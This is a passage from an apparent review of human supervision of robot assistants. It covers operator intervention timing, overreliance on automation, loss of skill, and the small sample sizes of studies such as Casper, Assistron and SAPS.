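Designers can avoid part of the problem by making the model's plan easy to check. An operator who hears "Do you want to pick up the screwdriver?" can catch a wrong goal without knowing how confident the model is. But the question covers only the goal, so the robot can still fail to carry out a goal it guessed correctly.

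### Who steps in, and when

Jiang and colleagues tested how experience affects the decision to intervene. Their 27 participants supervised a simulated tracked robot that explored tunnels on its own. The robot did not use a VLA. Eleven participants were novices, 11 knew something about robotics or AI but not this simulator, and five were experienced.

All participants watched the same four recorded missions. In each, the robot ran into trouble at a place the researchers had chosen, such as a narrow tunnel or steep slope. Participants could intervene once per mission by placing a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The mission then stopped, and the researchers later simulated what would have happened next.

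Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The robot explored more ground after interventions by those two groups than it did alone, but the difference was not significant after novices' interventions, and some novices made the result worse. One experienced participant admitted that the robot would probably have corrected itself if they had been more patient.

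The novices were still confident in their interventions, with an average rating of 7.0 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the intermediate group. Only 19 of the 27 people answered this question. The result suggests that people learn with a little experience how hard it is to decide when to overrule a robot, and that an operator's confidence is a poor guide to that decision.

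In one mission, the robot did better alone than with help from any group. It made its only serious mistake near the end, when it drove back into a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a new one. Few participants noticed. They found it easier to recognise a stuck robot than one moving smoothly in the wrong direction, which is how a VLA with the wrong goal would also behave.

Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help instead of leaving them to notice the problem. That favours systems such as Assistron and ARMADA over SAPS, at least for beginners. But the study included only five experts, and it didn't let participants intervene more than once, as real operators can. The statistical analysis also appears to treat each person's four missions as coming from four different people, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

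### Overreliance and loss of skill

Misuse of automation, or relying on it too much, has led to serious accidents. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is also a problem. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

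These cases show that trained crews can also rely too much on automation. A teleoperator is in a similar position when a model nearly always does the right thing. After a hundred good grasps, the operator could easily look away during the next one.

*Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. A robot running a version of the foundation model π0.5 handed parts and tools to 16 people assembling a radio. No one teleoperated the robot, but the participants depended on its timing and worked within its reach. The researchers compared a cautious version that updated its plan often with one that committed to longer movements. The second version was faster and needed fewer resets, but it made more mistakes and bumped participants' hands about eight times in total, compared with once for the cautious version.

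Eleven of the 16 preferred the faster version, and several said it was smoother. Even if people had no preference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. In the interviews, nobody said the bumps made them uncomfortable, and the questionnaires showed no significant differences. People may have judged the robot by its speed and smoothness more than by its errors. They may also have decided that a shorter wait was worth a light bump, so this doesn't prove overtrust.

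Loss of skill would take longer to appear. An operator who lets a model make every grasp gets little practice at grasping, yet has to step in when the model cannot do it. In the Adaptor study, people with two hours of practice succeeded by hand more than twice as often as people with half an hour. It is plausible, though not an established finding, that someone who had help from the first day would never reach the two-hour level, and that an experienced operator would slowly fall below it.

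The studies of Casper, Assistron and SAPS measured neither overreliance nor loss of skill. To measure overreliance, researchers could make the model head for the wrong object in a few runs among many good ones, then record how often operators caught the mistake and how long they took. Dragan and colleagues controlled the robot's predictions in much the same way with HERB. To measure loss of skill, researchers could test people's manual control before and after several weeks with an assistant and compare the results with those of people who had steered by hand throughout.

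### How far to trust the user studies

Of the 195 papers in the survey by Hagenow and colleagues, 41 had fewer than two participants, usually because they had no formal user study. Among the rest, the median was 10 participants. Casper, Assistron and SAPS had 13, 17 and 14 able-bodied participants, slightly more than usual.

Studies of this size can easily miss a real preference. Suppose 70% of all operators would prefer a certain assistant to manual control. In a study of 10 people, at least nine would have to prefer it for the result to be significant on a standard test, and that would happen only about 15% of the time. With 17 people, the chance of a significant result rises to 39%. A study that finds no significant difference in trust may have been too small to detect one.

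Casper's and Assistron's participants rated trust on different questionnaires, after different tasks and against different alternatives. The scores show which system each study's participants trusted more, but they cannot be compared across the studies to tell whether people trust Casper more than Assistron.

Most of the experiments in the survey lasted less than an hour. In Casper's, 10 pilot participants and 13 main ones used the system for more than 80 hours in total, or about three and a half hours each, which is still less than one working day. With more time, people might get used to movements that alarmed them at first, lose patience with questions they had found reassuring, or change what they ask for. Hagenow and colleagues imagine a robot that makes good coffee and terrible tea, whose owner gradually drinks more coffee. The owner might then report high trust on a questionnaire because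 they had stopped asking for tea.

Assistive robotics was the most common application in the survey, with 49 papers, but studies of assistants built on foundation models have included almost no disabled people. Casper and Assistron had no participants with a motor impairment, and SAPS had one. The able-bodied volunteers were also young, aged 18 to 40 for Assistron and 18 to 37 for SAPS. They used the robots for an afternoon and did not need them in daily life.

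The one participant with quadriplegia was also unusual in having long experience of controlling robot arms and none of using SAPS. His preference for teleoperation may reflect that familiarity as much as a wish for control. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing whether more practice with shared autonomy would lower the workload for people like him.
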